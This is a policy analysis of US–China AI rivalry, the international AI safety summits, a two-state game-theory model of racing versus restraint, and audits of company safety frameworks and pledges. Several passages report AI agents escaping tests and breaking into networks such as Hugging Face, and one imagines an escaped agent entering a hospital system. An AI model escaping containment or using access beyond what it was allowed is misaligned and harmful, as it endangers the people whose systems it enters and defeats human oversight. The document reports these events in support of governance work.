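Ó hÉigeartaigh has since questioned whether the race exists. He and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people at most cognitive tasks. They wrote that most of the influential policy advisers in China doubted that AGI was near, and that the government was putting its effort into spreading existing AI through the economy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, adds that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI. The latest five-year plan mentions it only as something to explore, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state-led AGI project would probably require.

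This is decent evidence about public policy but weaker evidence about anything secret. A government can change its plans much faster than it publishes them, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. A country can also compete for military or commercial advantage without caring about AGI.

The article has stronger evidence about who benefits from the story. It reports that OpenAI's submission on President Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data. A website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, the state's proposed safety law, would let China take the lead. But companies use the goal of beating China to support opposing policies, so that goal can't decide between them. Anthropic wants tight controls on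 chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology.

*Transformer* also describes how the rhetoric makes things harder for people who want restraint. The Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance in AI". Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was in Shanghai when it came out, heard a Chinese participant at a meeting say that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In Washington, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing on a panel with two Chinese scientists. These are anecdotes, but they show the same pressure in both countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race for lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

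Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead, but the American build-up continued.

### The reply that the rivalry is real

Many people who dislike race talk accept that the United States and China are rivals. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call competition "inevitable for now". Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says the competition and the risks are real, and objects only that the usual account of them is incomplete. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went much further in November 2026. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to the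 Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

Faster AI development could help stability under some conditions, a possibility Sarah Kreps considers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers. If the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when no government knows how far ahead its rival is, getting through it quickly has some appeal. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues against unbridled competition. The case for speed depends on developers being able to control what they build in a hurry, which is harder to assume after the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

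Hosts who ignore rivalry can end up with a text so bland that no rival has a reason to refuse it. If a government fears that a safety test would expose its best model to a competitor's spies, a rule on who sees the results might remove that fear, but appeals to humanity's shared future won't.

Part of this disagreement is about whether the contest has a finish line. *The Great AI Game*, a July 2026 analysis from the Austrian institute oiip, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that there is no such line and that the race is not worth running. A simple model shows why this matters so much.

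### An illustration with two states

The following numbers are invented. States A and B each choose between racing and restraint, such as holding back new models until outsiders have tested them. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best if both show restraint. But restraint is a gamble, because a state that holds back alone gets nothing. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will show restraint. A then expects

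- from restraint: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- from racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* > *p* + 2, which means *p* must exceed two-thirds.

Suppose A's officials are 80% confident that B will hold back. Restraint is worth 3.2 to them and racing 2.8, so they hold back too. Then months of speeches and headlines about a race lower their confidence to 50%, although the technology and both countries' interests haven't changed. Restraint is now worth 2 and racing 2.5. If B's officials have read the same headlines, both states race and each ends up with 2 instead of 4.

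A government can also do this damage to itself. A's minister may trust B and still promise voters that the country will win, because the promise is popular at home. B had deserved that trust, but its officials hear the speech, trust A less and start to race.

In this version of the game, reassurance through meetings, hotlines and published plans can raise *p* back above two-thirds, and restraint is then in both states' interests.

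If the payoff from racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner gains a lasting military advantage, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 2. That is more than the 4*p* from restraint at every possible value of *p*, so even a government certain that its rival would hold back would race. Better relations alone won't prevent this, so someone has to change the payoffs.

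Repetition is one way to do that. Suppose the states choose again every year, and B answers any cheating by racing from then on. A gains 1 in the year it cheats, by getting 5 instead of 4, and loses 2 in every later year. If A gives each year's payoff a weight of *d* relative to the year before, it does not gain by cheating when 2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, or *d* ≥ 1/3. A government that gives next year at least a third of the weight of this year would keep its word. The argument about a finish line matters because this reasoning fails if the first country to reach some level of AI wins for good, since there are then no later years in which to punish it.

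A conditional promise can help too. Suppose A promises to hold back only as long as B does, and inspectors would notice a breach at once. A's worst result is then 2, because it can start racing as soon as B does. If both states make this promise, neither can race alone for long. But if a breach takes a year to notice, the state racing alone gets 5 for that year and the other gets 0.

In practice, restraint comes in degrees, more than two countries matter, companies make many of the choices, and nobody knows the true payoffs. The model is still useful in a negotiation because it separates "they won't hold back" from "we would gain by racing even if they did", two claims that ministers often treat as one. Evidence about the rival's conduct can answer the first claim, but the second calls for inspections, penalties or a different bargain.

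### Who signed, who refused, and why

| Text | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley statement on testing, 2023 | Listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Seoul leaders' and ministers' texts, 2024 | Endorsed both | Endorsed neither | Endorsed both |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused | Endorsed | Refused |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

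Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley caused a dispute at home. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked Rishi Sunak in October 2023 to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, had already said that Britain could not protect its public from AI's dangers while excluding a leading country in the field. Sunak agreed with Cleverly, saying there could be no serious strategy "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers".

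Rishi Sunak settled the question of China's attendance at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit by splitting the event. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, shared the opening stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and both countries signed what Ritchie and colleagues call the first major international declaration on AI safety to include them both. British ministers had warned that some sessions would be for "like-minded" countries, and on the second day those countries dealt with testing. China had therefore agreed that the dangers existed but had no part in testing, the main practical response to them.

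That division continued when governments formed their network of AI safety institutes and left Chinese institutions out. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say this weakened the prospects for cooperation. China launched its own counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, with a proposal for international work on substantial risks.

China took no part in the leaders' session at Seoul. It sent officials to the ministers' meeting the next day but did not endorse their statement. Its reasons are unclear. The leaders' declaration refers to promoting "democratic values", which Beijing may have found hard to accept, and most of the leaders present were American allies. But China was still willing to talk. Its officials had met American ones in Geneva a week earlier for the two governments' first official talks on AI. Zhipu, a Chinese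 developer, also signed the company commitments at Seoul.

The positions reversed in Paris. China endorsed the statement, and US Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", warned other countries against partnering with authoritarian regimes, and attacked European regulation at length. The speech presented AI as a contest between states in which restraint means losing, though much of it was aimed at Europe rather than China.

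The United States gave no detailed public reason for refusing the statement. RUSI reports that observers widely guessed the statement's language on diversity and inclusion was part of the problem. Britain said it refused because the statement did not adequately address global governance and national security, and the prime minister's spokesman denied knowing Washington's reasons. Britain may also have been considering its relations with the new American government, but critics who count the two refusals together as a rejection of safety ignore Britain's stated reason.

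According to the report in *The Times*, the United States had wanted the Paris statement to leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final text left out existential risk but included the other two. If the report is right, the French hosts dropped the paragraph that safety researchers cared about most and still did not get the American endorsement. A host in that position could ask the objecting government for written assurance that it will endorse the changed text, and restore the paragraph if none comes.

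All three countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which names no severe risk and requires very little of anyone. Rivals can agree on more than this, since the United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Its commitments were light, so it shows only that rivals can describe a severe danger together, which they did not do in New Delhi.

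### The "middle powers" theme

In New Delhi, Kratsios, of the American delegation, rejected centralised oversight and presented American technology as a way for other countries to gain control over their own AI. Many delegates were more interested in what countries other than the United States and China could do together. A month earlier in Davos, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had urged "middle powers" to act together or see others decide for them, and this idea came up in much of the discussion in New Delhi.

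Such a coalition would face less pressure to treat every rule as helping a rival. Its members also have leverage as customers. They could agree, for example, that a developer must show the same test results before selling to any of their governments. A company that wanted those contracts would then have to comply wherever it was based.

But they cannot escape the rivalry entirely. According to oiip, no state other than the United States and China can realistically secure its own access to every layer of AI, from chips to models, however much it spends. Other states can only choose which kind of dependence to accept. Washington or Beijing could therefore offer a member cheap chips or models to leave the coalition, and some members need these more than others. Most leading developers would also remain under governments that had not joined.

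### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of AI safety talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former American officials' argument that such talks would serve US interests by giving Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument is useful for persuading sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to share less information.

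Rivalry can make a state look weak for even agreeing to talks. Asia Times reported that before the US and Chinese leaders met again in September, Chinese state media and commentators claimed the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. They pointed to AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

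Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue under this administration by the September visit, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. The visit produced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Both governments announced these results, which makes them more certain than if only one had. China's version is in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a four-sentence bulletin. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that the two militaries were to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, and describes China's statement as light on details.

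The incident channel may be the most useful of these. If an American company's AI agent got out of a test, as agents did several times in 2026, and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Beijing would see an attack from American servers. With a working channel, an American official could tell them within the hour that it was an accident and how to shut the agent out, rather than leaving them to guess. The channel helps only if somebody trained answers it and the other side believes them, and governments rarely build that trust during an emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. They also note that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

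In November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Trump told the forum that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled the technology (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Three days before their meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm meeting that left the chip dispute unresolved. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

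Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. So far this rests on his account, and his wording changed from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" and later to launching a "major military operation". The first wording would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the last might not if a general had ordered the operation. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi had made a narrower and clearer agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

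Bessent also insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, and the week's events support him. The United States tightened chip controls and discussed a shared military danger within days of each other. Rivalry did not prevent a narrow understanding, so a summit host can seek one without waiting for the rivalry to end.

### The UN's Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, in the same resolution that created its scientific panel. The first meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027. Every member state may attend, so no host has to defend inviting China or any other member.

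The Dialogue covers only non-military AI and cannot make rules. Its co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of the discussion. No government has to sign the summary or publicly refuse to, which avoids a repeat of Paris but also means that no government has accepted it. The co-chairs of the second meeting are supposed to look for "common understandings" on priorities, which will take harder bargaining.

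The US position limits what the Dialogue can do. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against the scientific panel's members. China has long wanted the UN to be the main forum for AI governance, which makes the UN look partisan to some Americans.

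A summit can still involve the UN without giving it control of the agenda. The host could report to the Dialogue each year on what governments agreed and invite countries that were not at the summit to comment in writing. This would give excluded countries a hearing and require only some staff time. However, the United States would probably refuse a declaration that promised to *follow* the Dialogue's conclusions, so the host should include that promise only if the wider support is worth losing US support.

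### What else a host can do, and the price

A neutral host makes it easier for both rivals to attend. Switzerland hosted the first official American–Chinese AI talks, and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests Singapore as a bridge because it has worked between Western and Eastern powers on cybersecurity. But there is only modest evidence that neutrality helps. Britain, a close American ally, got both countries' signatures in 2023, while France, another ally, got only China's. The politics in Washington mattered more than the venue. A neutral country also tends to have little power over developers, and may drop a contentious subject to keep both delegations from leaving. Geneva's organisers could guard against this by committing to a session on severe risks before either government confirms who will attend.

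If governments did technical work together before negotiating political texts, they could find out what they agree on before anyone has to defend a position in public. Testers from several countries could run the same test on the same openly available model and compare results. Any disagreement would then be about the method rather than about which country was winning. Some of this cooperation is already possible. After a 2025 conference in Singapore, researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere published a shared list of priorities for safety research.

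The main drawback of joint testing is the security risk. Testers who run a good test of whether a model can break into a power grid learn something about how to break into one. Officials can share a test's design and withhold the dangerous questions, but they then can't compare results as exactly. Export rules are another obstacle. The United States has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, on a trade blacklist, and a lawyer may advise an American tester not to work with it. The work is also slow, and a host who has promised results by the opening day may not want to wait another six months for the measurements.

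Narrow agreements on shared dangers have the best recent record. In a piece published by RUSI, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China, the United States and Britain all have far more computer systems to protect than any criminal group does, so all three lose if outsiders get hold of powerful models. He also expects the United States to accept a narrow focus more easily, because a narrow focus does not require broad regulation of society. At a summit, states could agree to warn each other about escaped agents, secure model files against theft by criminals, and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

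Narrow agreements between rival states leave other dangers unaddressed. Two governments can cooperate fully against terrorists who want pathogens while both use AI to watch their own citizens, and neither has an interest in raising the other's surveillance at a summit. A host who relies on narrow agreements alone will tend to end up with a list of dangers to states. Rights groups would need a separate part of the programme for dangers that governments themselves create, and that part would probably get fewer signatures.

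Experts meeting unofficially can discuss subjects that officials can't. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met at the Pugwash conferences from 1957 onwards, and many historians credit those meetings with helping to prepare the ground for arms control. The closest equivalent in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award. They first met in England shortly before the Bletchley summit. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, among them that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. The experts had identified a relevant danger, but no government had made their red line into a rule by the time AI agents broke into Hugging Face more than two years later.

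More such meetings are taking place. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, covers an October discussion at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Participants can test ideas without committing anyone, but that lack of commitment is also a weakness. Chinese experts may have little freedom to depart from official policy, and American experts risk the kind of attack that followed the Sanders panel. The same few scientists tend to appear at every meeting, and they know far more about loss of control than about welfare software. A summit host could ask such a group for two pages of proposals three months before the summit, publish them with the names of participants and funders, and have officials respond to each proposal.

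None of this removes the risk that a text everyone can sign will have little substance, but a host can reduce it by using more than one text. All governments could endorse a short declaration that names the dangers, as they did at Bletchley, and smaller groups could sign annexes with duties such as pre-release testing or incident reporting. Any country could join an annex later on the same terms. The split between the two days of Britain's summit did not allow this, because China could not have joined the testing statement simply by accepting its terms.

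Annexes also put disagreement on display, which hosts dislike, and they let a government sign the easy part and take credit for the whole. Countries that join an annex worry about rivals that don't. A conditional clause would ease that worry. Each signatory could promise to delay releases for testing once governments that are home to, say, four of the five leading developers have made the same promise, so no country would have to hold back alone. But the promise would bind nobody if the condition were never met, so the drafters should attach the condition only to duties that would make a country lose its lead. Other duties, such as reporting an escaped agent to the government whose hospital it has entered, should apply unconditionally.

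## Checking what was promised

No court enforces a summit pledge, so the only penalty for breaking one is embarrassment. For that to work, somebody has to compare what a company promised with what it did, and tell people whose opinion the company cares about.

Nobody in the summit series is responsible for checking whether promises are kept. The series has no secretariat, and each new host has its own theme to promote and little reason to chase promises made to someone else. Companies made the Seoul commitments to Britain and South Korea, but the deadline fell at the Paris summit, whose hosts had other priorities. The last entry in the update log on the UK government's page for the commitments, dated 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, records new signatories. The log doesn't show which companies had published a safety framework. Governments lost track of their own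 promises too. In Seoul, ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, but the Paris statement names no severe risk.

### Who published a safety framework

Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve of the twenty have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Several published theirs only in the days around the February 2025 deadline. xAI had only a draft by then, which it replaced in August.

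METR also keeps a running list, which shows nothing from 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. IBM summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having broken the pledge, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only the first six. The share that published is therefore 60% or 70%, depending on whether one counts IBM and Samsung.

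The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still published nothing 16 months after the deadline. None of the three Chinese signatories has a framework, but the failure is not specifically Chinese, because the other five companies without one are American, French, Emirati and South Korean.

Some of the eight may have an excuse. The commitments cover only frontier models, so a company that builds none could say it has nothing to write about, though it also had no need to sign. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports Mistral's objection that the index penalises developers who release their models openly, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. That objection responds to a low grade but doesn't explain a missing framework,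 since Meta published one while it was releasing open models.

### Three scorecards

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, borrowed largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and overseeing the people who make the decisions. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". The median score was 18%, and a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

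Most frameworks did fairly well on one point, with ten of the twelve scoring at least half for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. The gaps were elsewhere:

- Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet.
- All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could check.
- The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.
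- Seven gave internal auditors no role.
- None promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

A score of 18% doesn't mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul pledge, because some of the criteria, such as having internal auditors, weren't in the pledge. Under the pledge, though, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, so vague risk limits fall short of both the pledge and the aviation standard. The scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

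*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar review of the 2023 White House pledges. It split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each of the 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. Companies scored 53% on average. They scored highest on labelling AI-made sound and images, at 92%, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically. They scored lowest on protecting a model's files from theft, where 11 companies got zero. The paper gives the average for this pledge as both 17% and 22.9%, but the second figure is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks. Companies had not promised to publish evidence for most of the pledges, so some that scored zero may have acted without disclosing it, which is reasonable for some security measures.

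The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from test results to whistleblower protection. As Axios notes, the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several of the graders share its concerns. The letter grades therefore depend heavily on judgement, but the facts published with them are useful even to readers who would grade differently.

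| Company | Seoul framework, scored by Stelling and colleagues | White House pledges, scored by Wang and colleagues | Overall grade from the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C |
| G42 | 24% | Did not sign | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ |
| Google (DeepMind) | 20% | 77% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | Not graded |
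| xAI | 16% | Did not sign | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Did not sign | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Did not sign | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | No framework | Did not sign | D− |
| Mistral | No framework | Did not sign | F |

The White House scores are much higher mainly because that test was easier. A company could earn a full point for publishing any adequate evidence, while the framework study compared its plans with those of a nuclear operator. The higher scores are therefore not good evidence that companies took Washington more seriously than Seoul. Anthropic and OpenAI lead on all three measures, so their lead is more credible than if it rested on a single score.

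### Frameworks that became weaker

A company can rewrite its framework after publishing it. In its draft, xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards, but the August 2025 version omits this commitment. The draft also set specific limits on capabilities. xAI removed these limits a month after releasing Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded them.

Google DeepMind loosened some parts of its framework and strengthened others. The second version illustrated one threshold with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress, while the third refers only to "historical rates". The third version also allows the company to justify a release by arguing that its model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. But it covers manipulation, misaligned models and use inside the company more fully.

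In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Stelling and colleagues contrast its lengthy explanation of the change with the unexplained edits at xAI and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause, and that some companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

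It is debatable whether this breaks the Seoul pledge, and the text gives nobody the authority to decide. Companies may change their "approaches" if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did. Pausing alone may also do little good if a less careful rival carries on. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold has no exception for when competitors continue, and companies may change only how they meet the pledge. On that reading, a framework that makes the pause conditional no longer fulfils the pledge.

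### The same seven companies, four compliance rates

Seven of the companies in the institute's index signed the Seoul commitments. An official might have to tell ministers in Geneva how many of the seven met those commitments.

| Company | Framework by the Paris deadline | Framework by June 2026 | Has the company put it into practice? | Promise to stop if a model is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
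| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | "Substantially", it says | Weakened |
| OpenAI | Yes, marked "beta" | Yes | In progress | Weakened |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | In progress | Weakened |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | "Substantially", it says | Weakened |
| xAI | Draft only | Yes | In progress | No procedure links thresholds to release |
| Z.ai | No | No | – | None published |
| Mistral | No | No | – | None published |
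| **Compliance rate** | **4 of 7 (57%)** | **5 of 7 (71%)** | **2 of 7 (29%)** | **0 of 7** |

The official could honestly report 71%, because five companies have published frameworks. She could also report 29%, because the pledge requires companies to follow their frameworks, and only two say they have largely done so. The 29% relies on companies' own accounts, and a company can count towards it by fully carrying out an undemanding plan. The zero in the last column is the harshest figure, because it gives no credit for a weakened promise, which may still have some force. A host who wants good news will choose 71%, so whoever writes the next pledge should say in advance which column will be used to judge compliance.

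### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a broken Seoul pledge concerns Google, which released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the report in which developers usually describe their safety tests. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) pointed out two weeks later that Google had also promised the White House it would report on all major releases that advanced the state of the art. Google published a short card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it published details of specific tests and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

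On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of a "failure to honour" its commitments, in a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI UK. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name its outside testers and say when they tested. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and others had rigorously checked Gemini 2.5. Google told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

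Google had also defended itself in April, when a product director called the release "experimental" and said a card would come with the full launch. But days earlier, Google had offered the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

Google has a fair case on the wording alone. Under the Seoul text, companies are to report publicly, but with no set date, and to consider outside tests only "as appropriate". The parliamentarians' case is stronger on the pledge's purpose, because a report that comes out after millions of people have started using a model can't help anyone object to its release. Their complaint about unnamed testers also has some support in the text, under which companies are to explain how outsiders take part.

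Other companies have done much the same. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, and xAI had not released one for Grok 4 by the time of the letter. PauseAI UK said it singled out Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A pledge to publish safety reports on or before the day the public can use the model would have settled most of the argument.

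### New Delhi: little to check so far

The 13 companies that signed in New Delhi have until the Geneva summit to publish findings on how people use their systems, so none has missed the deadline. Nobody appears to be preparing to check whether they publish. The Future of Life Institute's July index lists who signed the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice but has no entry for New Delhi. After the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI called for standardised monitoring of AI's effects, which would help, though it is a broader task than tracking the 13 signatories.

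Some of them will find it easy to comply. Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing usage data before they signed, so either could keep the pledge by publishing a new report in 2027, but that wouldn't show that the pledge had changed anything. A fair review would compare each company's reports before and after February 2026. The promise about language is vaguer and will be harder to check.

### Building follow-up into a pledge

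A public register is the cheapest remedy. METR's list already works as one for Seoul, but it depends on one organisation's goodwill and mainly records whether a document exists. An official register could have an entry like this for each company:

| Field | Example: the New Delhi promise on usage data |
|---|---|
| Promise | Publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use the company's systems |
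| Practice before signing | Links to any earlier reports |
| Due date | 21 June 2027 |
| What counts as keeping it | A public report with its method, covering at least six months of use |
| Changes | Each revision, with the old wording beside the new |
| Verdict | Kept, partly kept or missed, with reasons and the company's reply |

The register should also list major developers that did not sign. Otherwise Mistral looks worse than DeepSeek, which never promised a framework and has not published one either.

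Reviewers can judge pledges more reliably when the wording is measurable. In the White House study, two researchers scored every item separately and disagreed on about a quarter, largely because the pledges were ambiguous. Wang and colleagues recommend that pledges define what evidence would show completion, fit the kind of company that signs, and require a public progress report, for instance after six months. Companies may agree only to targets they have already met, so the register needs a field for what each company was already doing before it signed.

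The reviewer should be independent of both the signatories and the host, because signatories want good marks and a host wants its summit to look successful. The existing reviewers all have some stake or connection. METR helped to invent safety frameworks, SaferAI advised one signatory, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter rules. These ties don't invalidate their findings, but a company can use them to dismiss a bad score. Several governments could jointly pay a small panel whose term spans at least two summits. The panel would publish its method first, give companies two weeks to correct factual errors, and then publish its findings without asking anyone's permission.

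In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a much more ambitious international agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, that could grow out of the summits and the network of testing institutes. It would monitor national rules on frontier AI, and countries without approved rules could not import advanced chips. This would make follow-up enforceable. But Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of computing power, which inspectors can see, and says the case would be much weaker otherwise. There is reason to doubt that assumption, because Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models below 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Belfield uses to define frontier systems. The agency would also take years or decades to set up, whereas a review panel could start next year.

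The panel also needs occasions to report. The New Delhi and Geneva summits are sixteen months apart, long enough for a company to forget a promise or for the person who made it to change jobs. A two-hour video meeting halfway between the summits would let reviewers warn companies that are falling behind. At the summit, the host could give the panel half an hour in the main session, before companies sign anything new. Hosts may resist because they want chief executives on stage and investment announcements. Writing the session into the pledge would therefore be safer, since the next host would inherit it.

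Public scoring has some effect on companies, though it is hard to say how much. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was influencing discussions inside companies. Five of the nine companies answered it in 2026, but xAI stopped answering, and while the institute was grading them, four of the five that replied weakened their promises to pause.

### From pledge to law

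European and American laws now require some of what companies promised in Seoul. Under the EU's code of practice, which the AI Act backs, developers of the most advanced models give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Mistral has signed the code, so the office may receive a framework from the company that the public has never seen.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. If the law had applied in July 2025, California could have asked whether xAI broke its framework by releasing Grok 4 without the test results it had promised to share.

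The laws also go beyond the Seoul text, which includes no duty to report incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both require notice within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The EU code sets a limit of two to 15 days, depending on severity. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any external body, but such laws can require a report regardless of a company's own policy.

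If a law lets a state fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to replace "will" with "may". xAI and Google DeepMind both loosened their wording in 2025 as such laws approached, though the timing doesn't prove the motive. But the institute found that five leading developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines neared. To keep companies from weakening their frameworks, a law can set minimum contents, as the EU code does, instead of enforcing whatever each company chooses to write. California's maximum fine is also tiny for a company that spends billions on computing.

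Critics say that pledges delay laws like these. Deshmukh and colleagues warn that treating voluntary schemes as legitimate can create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. Britain seems to be an example, though it might have delayed legislating even without a pledge. It helped to secure the Seoul commitments, and its new government promised in 2024 to legislate on frontier AI, but Ritchie and colleagues found that it had not done so by the following year. According to reports that TIME cites, the government put off the legislation so that it could stay closer to the Trump administration.

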